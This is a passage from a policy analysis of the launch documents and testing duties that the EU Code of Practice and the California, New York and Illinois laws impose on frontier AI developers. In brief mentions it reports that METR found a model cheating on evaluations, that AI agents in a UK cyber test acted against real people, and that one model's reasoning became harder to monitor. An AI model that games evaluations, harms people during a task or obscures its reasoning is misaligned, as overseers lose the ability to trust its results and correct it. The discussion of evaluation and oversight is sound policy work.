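Holding companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. Public criticism pushes them to promise more, and New York's demand for detail may too. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework, unless they are reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Its law is still much weaker than the Code on testing time, because a California official who thinks a test was too short has to find a broken promise, while the AI Office can ask whether the time was adequate.

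### Outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, both the developer's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model. Besides the lighter regime mentioned above, the only exception is for a developer that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The appendix suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. A developer that uses this exception must count the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

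The evaluators must also get adequate time, so the 20-day example applies to them too. A company that opened a 20-day call and then gave the evaluators it found 20 days to work would need 40 business days, or eight weeks. It could finish the call before training ends, because it doesn't need a model to start looking for evaluators.

Demand for evaluators could easily outgrow supply. The chapter's chairs assumed that its duties would cover about 5 to 15 companies, but they also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years.

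Testing capacity can also disappear at short notice. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most work only around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer counting on those tests for a September launch would have needed another evaluator or a later date.

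An evaluator's independence is harder to judge than its availability. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, was probably free to reach its own conclusions but less free to publish them, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But it also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

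### How long outside evaluators have had

Few developers publish how long outside testing lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. miclchen compiled the list using Claude for the research and spot-checked the results. The table combines the list's 2026 entries with later figures from METR and Anthropic.

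| Model | Evaluator | Disclosed period | Approximate business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One-week window | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 2–9 April | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Unknown |
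| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

Every disclosed period is well short of 20 business days, and the longest is 10. The best recent case came earlier, when METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. miclchen puts the evaluation itself at three weeks.

None of this proves that a developer broke the Code. The Code gives 20 days only as an example, and that figure includes preparation and analysis, while the periods in the table cover only access to the model. The AI Office also could not enforce anything until August 2026, and Mythos 5.1 is the only model in the table released since then. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It used its 10 days of access for a few extra tests. Anthropic's own staff ran most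 of the evaluations, and the company doesn't say how long they took.

The short periods seem to have affected what evaluators could conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop.

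Developers also choose their evaluators and can leave out a well-known one. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. This was not in itself a breach, because the Code doesn't entitle any particular organisation to access, but it meant that one experienced tester had no findings to offer before launch.

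Longer access just before launch might not be the best remedy. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version comes too late, because some of the worst failures could happen while the developer is using the model internally. It calls for evaluators to work inside the developer with the same access as employees.

AI companies committed to a form of embedded evaluation in September 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. If embedded evaluation works, it could also save time before launch,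 since evaluators who already know the model and the company's systems can prepare their tests during training.

### Mistakes that cost time near launch

A common risk is that evaluators test a version of the model that the company doesn't launch. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, and the outside evaluators of Mythos 5.1 tested different versions, some without the usual safety training. Testing a version without safeguards is deliberate and useful. The problem arises when the developer keeps training after the tests and the final model becomes more capable than the one they tested.

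Suppose a company finishes 20 business days of testing and then switches to a better release candidate. Repeating all the tests would take another four weeks. The company could instead run a short set of automated tests on the new version, which might take three days, and repeat the full tests only for risks where the scores changed. If the new version is clearly better at hacking, the company can no longer rely on the old cyber results, but it might still be able to rely on the biology results.

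Rushed tests can also contain errors. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. Those scores had little to do with severe risks, but a similar error in a cyber test could put a model in the wrong tier, and the company might find out only after launch.

Hiring evaluators late is easier to avoid. A company that starts looking when it picks its release candidate may face the full eight weeks of searching and testing, most of it on the critical path. It also can't easily use the exception for failed searches, which requires the search to have started early.

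The last mistake is to rewrite the framework just before launch, perhaps because the model has reached a tier whose safeguards aren't ready. In the EU, it isn't clear whether the two-week deadline then applies again. The deadline is most naturally read as applying to having a framework at all, so a small update would not restart it, but a company that replaced its whole framework three days before launch would find that harder to argue. The company may also have to decide again whether the risks are acceptable under the new criteria, and perhaps repeat some of the tests.

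In California and New York, a developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. A company could therefore change its framework on 1 June, launch on 3 June and publish the new text on 1 July. For four weeks, outsiders would be comparing the launch with rules the company no longer used, unless its transparency report mentioned the change. But a company that keeps its framework and doesn't follow it commits a violation in both states. Critics accused OpenAI of not following its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex.

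## Writing and filing the European documents

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice writes a Model Report for the AI Office on each systemic-risk model. It also needs the four documents that the AI Act requires for general-purpose models, including the technical file and the public summary of training content. All of these are due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. The developer can write most of the pages while training or testing the model. But it cannot make the Model Report's central argument, that the risks are acceptable, until it has the last important test results.

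### The model and its intended behaviour

The Code's safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, sets out the contents of the Model Report in Measures 7.1 to 7.5. Measure 7.1 covers the model's architecture, abilities and tendencies, how it was trained, and how it differs from its developer's other models on the market. The developer also explains how it has used the model so far, including to develop, oversee or test other models, and describes each version that it will sell or use. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 would count as two versions of one model.

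The developer must also specify how it intends the model to behave. This specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them when they conflict, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). A link to a published document is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents of this kind, so they should have little new to write.

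The Code doesn't state how detailed the specification must be. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that it needs every detail that could significantly affect a systemic risk, because it is meant to help the AI Office judge the safeguards. For example, a rule against helping people obtain biological weapons doesn't settle whether the model may give general facts about them. Chan counts more than 800 potential conflicts between pairs of principles in OpenAI's published specification, but by the same reasoning a developer would need to explain only those that matter for severe risks.

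Chan also thinks the developer must supply the system prompt for every product it builds on the model, since the prompts can differ in ways that affect risk. This reading seems sensible, but it is not official guidance. Product teams may still be editing the prompts in launch week, so although they are short, they could be among the last items ready.

### The reasons for proceeding

Measure 7.2, the core of the report, requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The developer must also describe how it reached its decision and whether outside evaluators or anyone else influenced it.

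The company must then list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe to sell, despite strong biology skills, because a filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests. An obvious condition is that someone publishes a reliable way past the filter. If that happens, the company has to update the report, and having listed the condition before launch makes the problem harder to explain away.

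Developers largely decide how much justification counts as "detailed". Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Code lets companies decide what is relevant and how fully to defend it. One of the paper's examples is from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model was able but unwilling. Erring toward overstating the danger is defensible, but it is a judgment about which mistake is worse, and OpenAI presents it in the card as an ordinary detail of method.

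The developer has to describe in the Model Report how it scored its evaluations, which partly addresses this objection. The AI Office should learn that refusals counted as successes, but it might not learn what else the company considered or why it chose this rule.

### Test results and samples

Measure 7.3 probably accounts for most of the pages. The developer describes how it identified the risks, how each harm could happen, how likely and severe each would be, and its assumptions about how people will use the model. It also compares the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out the model's abilities as fully as they can.

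It then reports all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It describes each evaluation's tasks, scoring and methods for bringing out the model's abilities, and compares the scores across versions and with human scores where they exist.

The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A company with 60 such evaluations would supply at least 300 samples. A script can collect them quickly, but staff would probably want to read them before sending them to a regulator, and some would be long records of a model working through a task.

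The samples allow officials to notice problems that a score hides, such as the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model cheats in half of its attempts, five random samples have a 97% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.5^5). The chance falls to 41% if it cheats in one attempt in ten, and to 5% if it cheats in one in a hundred, so five samples are likely to miss rare problems. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to add any particular records that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and by allowing the AI Office to ask for a larger random sample later.

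The report also describes the access and other resources that the test teams had, presumably including how long they had to work. The developer can instead have outside evaluators send their part of this information directly to the AI Office. Either way, officials should know how long testing lasted, which companies rarely publish.

### Safeguards, plans and outside reports

The developer explains why each safeguard against misuse or loss of control is strong enough and what its limitations are. As an example of a limitation, the Code says that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour harder to spot later. The developer also states which kinds of attackers it aims to stop from stealing the model, and how.

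The developer also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how later models may differ and what new safeguards it intends to add. Under the chapter, these plans can change, so a company that drops one has not broken a promise to the AI Office.

Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Since the requirement covers only "available" reports, an evaluator's unfinished report probably doesn't delay the filing. The developer must also explain its choice of evaluator or, if it used none, why it qualified for an exception.

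Under Measure 7.5, the Model Report should describe anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape. The Code's examples include a new architecture that makes training much more efficient, a training technique that makes it easier to spread a run over many sites, and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Martino Lena notes that, according to Astra's system card, monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. This is very close to the last example, so the AI Office should have received it in the Model Report as well.

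Several rules reduce the amount of writing required. A developer can refer to documents it has already given the AI Office, and it can cover several models in one report if the assessment of one can't be understood without the others. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail if they lack the staff.

### What can be ready before the last tests

| Part of the Model Report | Can be drafted early | Needs the final version or final results |
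|---|---|---|
| Model and intended behaviour (7.1) | Architecture, training method, principles | Measured abilities, list of versions, system prompts |
| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | Acceptance criteria, outline of the argument, many of the conditions that would undermine it | The conclusion, safety margins, account of the decision |
| Risk assessment and safeguards (7.3) | Harm scenarios, descriptions of tests, security measures, six-month plans | Scores, samples, risk estimates, evidence that safeguards work |
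| Outside reports (7.4) | Choice of evaluators | The evaluators' findings |
| Wider risk landscape (7.5) | New architectures and training methods | Unexpected behaviour found in testing |

If the final test results match what the drafters expected, they can insert the scores and finish quickly. If the model lands in a higher risk tier than expected, they have to rewrite the argument, but the writing is unlikely to be the main delay because the company may also need stronger safeguards and another round of tests.

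If a team drafts the case for launching early, it may be tempted to read a borderline result as support for that case. The team could guard against this by writing down in advance which results would change the conclusion. Most of that work overlaps with the list of conditions the developer has to write anyway.

### Filing by launch, or up to 15 business days later

Measure 7.7 requires the developer to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The developer can send a public link or use a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. It may redact only what national security law requires.

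The AI Office does not have to approve or read the report before launch, so a developer could file it and launch the model on the same day.

The developer can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim report without delay. The interim report contains everything in Measures 7.2 and 7.5: the detailed justification, the conditions that would undermine it, how the developer made the decision, and any material changes to the risk landscape. For a launch on Monday 1 March 2027, the extended deadline for the full report would be Monday 22 March.

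Under this extension, a company must still complete the full risk assessment before the model reaches the market, and it can hardly write a detailed justification without that assessment. The extension postpones only the rest of the write-up, such as the full tables of results, the random samples and the description of security.

The extension therefore usually saves much less than 15 days before launch. Suppose that after the last test a company needs three business days to finish its reasons for proceeding and the section on the risk landscape, and eight to finish the full report, with different people working on the two at once. The earliest it can launch is three business days after the test with the extension, rather than eight without it, so the extension saves five business days.

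The Code seems to let the developer finish writing the report during the 15 days, though the wording is ambiguous. Commitment 7 has the developer create the report before placing the model on the market, while Measure 7.7 lets it delay "providing" the report. Read literally, this means the finished report should already exist on launch day. But that would make the extension almost useless, and its stated purpose is to make launches easier.

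The Code also doesn't specify how or when the AI Office decides that a company is acting in good faith. A careful developer would ask the AI Office before relying on the extension, because if it disagreed after launch, the full report would already be late.

### The four documents under Article 53

The Article 53 documents depend much less on risk testing than the Model Report does.

| Document | Main contents | Who receives it | Deadline |
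|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file (Annex XI) | Architecture and size, training process and data, computing and energy used | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Complete at market placement, then kept current |
| Information for companies building on the model (Annex XII) | Abilities and limits, permitted uses, inputs and outputs, how to integrate it | Those companies | Available from market placement |
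| Copyright policy | How the developer follows EU copyright law and respects opt-outs | Nobody automatically | In place by market placement, and in practice before data collection |
| Summary of training content | Types, sources and approximate amounts of data | The public | Published by market placement |

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page offers a Model Documentation Form that covers both the technical file and the information for other companies. Each item on the form is marked for those companies, the AI Office or the national authorities, so a developer can fill it in once and give each reader the relevant parts. The training and product teams will already know most of the answers. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these two documents unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still need the copyright policy and the public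 summary.

Systemic-risk models need a fuller technical file. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories cover the extra items through Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter, which requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, its evaluations and its safeguards. Much of this overlaps with the Model Report. The developer must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. It must also keep track of its key risk decisions, but it need not compile those records in one place until the AI Office requests them.

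OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act* directs customers to a form where they can request model documentation. This fits the duty, which is to inform companies that build on the model, not the public. But an outsider can confirm only that the form exists, not that the documentation was ready on launch day.

The copyright policy is short, but it is the hardest of the four documents to fix late. If a company's crawler ignored websites' opt-outs two years before launch, a policy written in launch week would not undo that. The company might have to remove the data and, if the model had already been trained on it, perhaps retrain the model. A company that followed the rules while collecting data only has to keep the written policy up to date.

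### What stays confidential

The Model Report contains information that competitors would want, such as new training methods and plans for the next six months. It also contains information that attackers could use, such as weaknesses in the safeguards. Article 78 of the AI Act protects the confidentiality of what companies send to the AI Office, which makes it more reasonable to demand an almost unredacted report.

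Measure 10.2 requires a public summary of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A summary of a Model Report needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. The developer can remove details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a Model Report summary if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that has already met the Code's conditions.

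Measure 10.2 sets no deadline either. A company that published its summary a few weeks after launch would not clearly break the Code, but the summary would come too late to inform public debate about whether to launch.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has 20 numbered pages and serves as both the public summary of its EU framework and its framework under California law. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory, and it doesn't forecast when a model will reach the next tier. The Code requires both manipulation tiers and forecasts in the full framework. OpenAI may well have included them in the version for the AI Office, but readers can't tell from the public summary.

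For individual models, OpenAI treats the Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, and it publishes details in system cards. The two reports can share a lot of material, but the Californian one is public, so they can hardly be identical unless OpenAI publishes everything it gives the AI Office.

### Training summaries in practice

The training summary is the only European launch document that every developer must publish in full, so it is the best public evidence of how companies handle these deadlines. Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, even for open-source models.

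OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and is dated 2 September, the day before the model reached the EU market. Much of it is ticked boxes and short descriptions. OpenAI ticked the highest band for the amount of data in all four categories: more than 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These bands have no upper limit, so a model trained on ten times as much data could have the same boxes ticked.

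The form also asks for the most relevant domain names that the company's crawlers visited. OpenAI listed kinds of sites, such as "legal and government resources", but no domain names. It named GPTBot as its crawler and gave the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. It did not explain why that period begins more than two years before OpenAI existed. Perhaps the dates include material that others collected earlier.

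Some of Astra's training data dates from as late as 6 August, four weeks before launch. A developer can't finalise the summary while it is still adding data, but it can prepare almost everything else. Filling in the form at this level of detail should take days at most, and legal review probably takes up much of that time.

Other companies' summaries have similar gaps. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, 2026) proposed a framework for judging the summaries' quality. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported grades for 38 of the 39 summaries it had found. Most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. None listed the specific websites crawled, and most that used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, didn't give the version.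 The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's were on a general help page, separate from its model documentation.

AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists another 20 models that the lab thought needed a summary and had none, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. The total is preliminary and depends partly on what counts as a separate model. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that one summary might be enough if Sol is built on Luna. The gap among Chinese developers is harder to explain this way, because the lab found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax.

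The publication dates are more informative than the grades. The duty to publish a summary already covered GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models when they came out in 2025, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only brief notes on their training data, far less detailed than the template. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is from 29 July. The first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), which covers an older model, followed a day later, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

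The simplest explanation is that OpenAI gave the deadline little weight until the AI Office could enforce it. The missing summary didn't delay GPT-5.5, because the company launched without it. Astra's summary was ready on time, a month after enforcement began, and a seven-page form is unlikely to have delayed that launch either.

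## Publishing the California and New York transparency reports

A developer publishes its California transparency report on its own website, whereas in Europe it gives most of its launch documents to a regulator. The California report can be much shorter than the European Model Report, and a developer that has finished its risk assessment could probably write it in a few days. New York copied California's list of what the report must contain and will apply it from 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law.

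### The eleven items

Section 22757.12(c) of California's Business and Professions Code requires every frontier developer to publish seven items and large frontier developers to add four summaries.

| Item | Who owes it | When the developer can write it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's website | All | Any time |
| A way for a person to contact the developer | All | Any time |
| Release date | All | Once the date is fixed |
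| Languages the model supports | All | Once product testing settles them |
| Kinds of output, such as text or images | All | During product work |
| Intended uses | All | During product work |
| General restrictions or conditions on use | All | Once the terms of use are final |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments under the framework | Large | Mostly during testing |
| Summary of their results | Large | After the last test |
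| Summary of how far outside evaluators took part | Large | After the evaluators finish |
| Summary of other steps taken under the framework | Large | Shortly before launch |

The seven basic items could fit on one page. The four summaries take more work, but the law sets no minimum length or level of detail. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, calls the approach "very light-touch" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A company could argue that two sentences on biological weapons, one describing the test and one giving the result, are a summary. A company that tested very little would have little to summarise, and its report would still be complete, but it would not have followed its framework if it had promised more testing there.

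The last item is the vaguest because the "other steps" depend on the company's framework. If the framework requires a risk committee to approve each release, the company should state in the report whether the committee did so.

### Publishing at the moment of release

The statutes in both states let a developer publish the report before or at the same time as it deploys a model, so a company can schedule the report and the release for the same minute. Law firms' summaries can make the deadline sound stricter. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), for example, says a developer must publish the report "before deploying" a model.

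A company must publish the report by the time it releases the model, and posting it even a few hours later misses the deadline. The law can therefore delay a launch by however long the company needs to finish the report's eleven items once everything else is ready.

Most large developers will include the report in a system card, which the law expressly allows. But the duty covers only the eleven items, and a system card usually contains far more. Suppose a company needs ten business days after its last test to finish a long system card, but only two to write the four summaries. This part of the law would let it launch after two business days with a short report and publish the full card eight business days later, so delaying the launch until the full card is ready would be the company's choice.

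If the company's framework promises a full system card at launch, publishing the card late would break the framework, which is itself a violation. Publishing only a bare report on launch day would also attract criticism, especially for a company that used to publish a full card.

A long card about weapons and cyberattacks might also omit basic items such as the supported languages, because these are normally on a product page. The law accepts the information "as part of a larger document", but it doesn't clearly allow a developer to spread it over several web pages. A half-page list of the required information at the front of the card would avoid both problems.

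### What the developer may leave out

A developer may redact information where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it redacted, and keep the unredacted information for five years. It doesn't need anyone's approval for the redactions before publication.

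These grounds for redaction are much wider than those for the European Model Report, which a developer can redact only where national security law requires it. The difference makes sense because the Model Report is confidential and the Californian report is public. But a company that writes one document to serve as both reports will have to prepare a public version, probably in the last days before launch, when the final results arrive.

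Redactions may turn out to be rare in transparency reports. Because the law requires only summaries, a company can describe a safeguard in general terms and leave out a weakness it would otherwise have to redact. It then has no redactions to justify, though the report may still omit a lot.

### False and misleading statements

California forbids every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from misleading people in any important way about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it handles those risks. Large developers are also forbidden from making misleading claims about following their frameworks. Both rules exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, an exception the legislature added after objections to the bill.

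The rules aren't limited to the transparency report. Read literally, they also cover a launch-day blog post or an interview with the chief executive.

Before launch, someone therefore has to check the company's public claims against its test records. Suppose outside experts try for two weeks to get past a model's biology filter and fail. The company then trains the model further, releases it, and writes in the system card that outside experts could not defeat its safeguards. This is true of the version they tested but could mislead readers about the released version. Naming the version they tested would fix the problem, but only someone who knew the histories of both versions would notice it.

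On 15 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegation of misleading the public overlaps with what SB 53 forbids, but a state can usually bring such a claim under older consumer protection law too, so the suit alone is weak evidence of how courts will apply the new rules.

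### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing.

An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers dropped that requirement to address opposition to the bill, and the summaries are now confidential.

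The schedule does not depend on launch dates. Suppose a company sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter, and its staff start using a new model on 10 January. The state gets the summary covering that internal use on 31 March, which is 11 days after a public release on 20 March, or more than 11 weeks before one on 20 June.

The state would get more timely information if developers sent a summary before each major release, and the law would allow that schedule. But developers have little reason to choose it, because it would make a routine filing one more task in the weeks before launch.

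The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that makes no assessment in a quarter seems to have nothing to send. The framework has to describe how the company assesses and manages risk from internal use, but the company decides how often to make assessments. As with testing before launch, the state depends heavily on what the developer has promised.

### What New York copied and what it added

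The March 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act repealed the text that Governor Hochul had signed in December, including its ban on unsafe deployment, and replaced it with a new article. The New York State Senate's text has the same seven basic items and four summaries as California's, in almost the same words. It also has the same provisions on system cards, redactions and misleading statements. A report that meets California's requirements should therefore meet New York's without changes for now.

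New York may add to the list. The Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to administer the law. The office can make rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The Act's examples include providing information about serious incidents after they happen and sending safety frameworks to the office. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's law gives its agency no comparably broad power.

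New York could therefore lengthen the launch-day report without passing another law. It is less clear whether the office could make developers wait for its approval. The Act describes a system of disclosure, and a rule that blocked a model's release until officials had read the report would probably be challenged in court.

The office also has more control over reports on internal use. A developer that wants a different schedule has to request it and get the office's agreement. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider asking for less frequent summaries.

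New York's disclosure statement has no equivalent in California. Most of it is simple, but a privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A start-up that has been through several funding rounds might need a few days to compile this list accurately. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners of 50% or more. A private company that went public would probably have to renew its statement early, because the information would have changed materially. The office will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so outsiders will easily be able to check whether a developer is on it.

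According to the New York State Senate's codified text, the whole article takes effect on 1 January 2027, with no phase-in. A large developer already operating a frontier model in New York will need a published framework and a disclosure statement on that day, even if it has no launch planned for months.

### Illinois

Illinois has enacted its law as Public Act 104-0538. The final text on the Illinois General Assembly's site has the same eleven items as California's law, but it differs from the California and New York laws in several ways.

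| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the four summaries | Not specified | Not specified | Machine-readable |
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
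| Changing the three-month schedule | Developer decides | Office must agree | Agency's agreement seems necessary |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The duty to publish transparency reports in Illinois seems to start on 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The framework and audit duties have their own later date, but the paragraph on transparency reports has none. For the first year, then, a large developer would have to summarise assessments made under its framework before Illinois required it to have one. This shouldn't cause much trouble in practice, since the same company will already have a framework for California.

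The requirement for machine-readable summaries is meant to make claims about models easier to verify. The Act doesn't define "machine-readable." A PDF of a system card contains text that software can extract, but a regulator might expect something more structured, such as a data file listing each test and its score.

A company can't safely assume that its system card meets the format requirement, because the Illinois provision on system cards covers the paragraphs that list the basic items and the summaries, and the format requirement is in a separate paragraph. Producing the file should take about a day if the company already stores its results in a database, but longer if staff have to copy them from a finished document.

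The auditor will check whether a developer substantially complied with the framework and reporting duties, including the duty to publish on time. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the published documents, so it could notice if a summary left out an awkward result. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report, which will usually be long after the launches it covers. But companies will know when they write a transparency report that an independent auditor may compare it with the full record.

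### Whether these laws are still in force as written

California doesn't seem to have amended SB 53 in its 2026 session. On 30 September, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced new laws on subjects including workplace surveillance, health care, watermarks and gene synthesis. None of the measures it describes changes the duties of frontier developers. One strengthens the "California AI Transparency Act", which has a similar name to SB 53 but is a separate law about identifying AI-generated material. The stronger rules for developers that the state recommended in November would need further action.

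The federal government has opposed state laws like these three but has not overridden them so far. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration's later policy framework calls for federal law to override state rules, including those on AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless Congress or a court overrides these laws.

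In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

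It is debatable how much of SB 53 that wording would cover. The safety framework and the summaries of internal use apply while a company is developing models, so the wording appears to cover them. California could argue that the transparency report concerns deployment instead. Either way, the draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law, so it might have replaced one launch document with another and saved little time.

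Federal proposals have since moved away from pre-emption. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major bills or drafts on frontier AI were before Congress by early December. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

Colorado's AI law has so far had more trouble in the courts. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, published by Addicting Info in late October, treats it as the test case. The outcome could affect the other states, depending on the court's reasoning. Meanwhile, New York is registering developers. A company launching a frontier model in December 2026 should treat California's duties as fully in force and expect New York's to start on time.

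If the states agree, a future federal law could also replace some duties. California and New York can accept equivalent federal rules in place of their own rules on reporting serious incidents, but not in place of the transparency report. Illinois can treat a developer that meets a suitable federal standard as complying with its whole Act, if that standard includes equivalent independent audits.

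### Checking a system card from September 2026

An outsider might, for example, apply California's list to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Anthropic published the card in September 2026, when SB 53 was in force and the RAISE Act was not.

An outsider first has to find out whether the law covers the model, which can't be determined from the public evidence. Kaplan said that most of the year's Claude models fell below the state threshold, but the exceptions are unnamed. This model may be one of them, but that is a guess. If it is not an exception, the card is voluntary.

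European documents don't help much in working out whether a model reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model trained on exactly 10 trillion tokens would reach the threshold at about 1.7 trillion parameters, and one trained on 30 trillion would reach it at about 560 billion. An outsider can't tell which side of the threshold Astra is on without knowing both its token count and its parameter count.

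If the Anthropic model is covered, the seven basic items are easy to check because each is either in the card or not, but the four summaries require more judgment.

| Required summary | What Anthropic and its evaluators disclosed | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | For cyberattacks, two risk tiers and where the model falls | Present for cyberattacks |
| Results | Tier 1 for cyberattacks, approaching Tier 2; no automated tests of AI research ability | Clear on cyberattacks, thin on AI research |
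| Involvement of outside evaluators | METR had 10 business days and relied mainly on Anthropic's material; evaluators tested several versions | Present in useful detail |
| Other steps under the framework | Different safeguards for Fable and Mythos | Partly present; a full check needs the framework |

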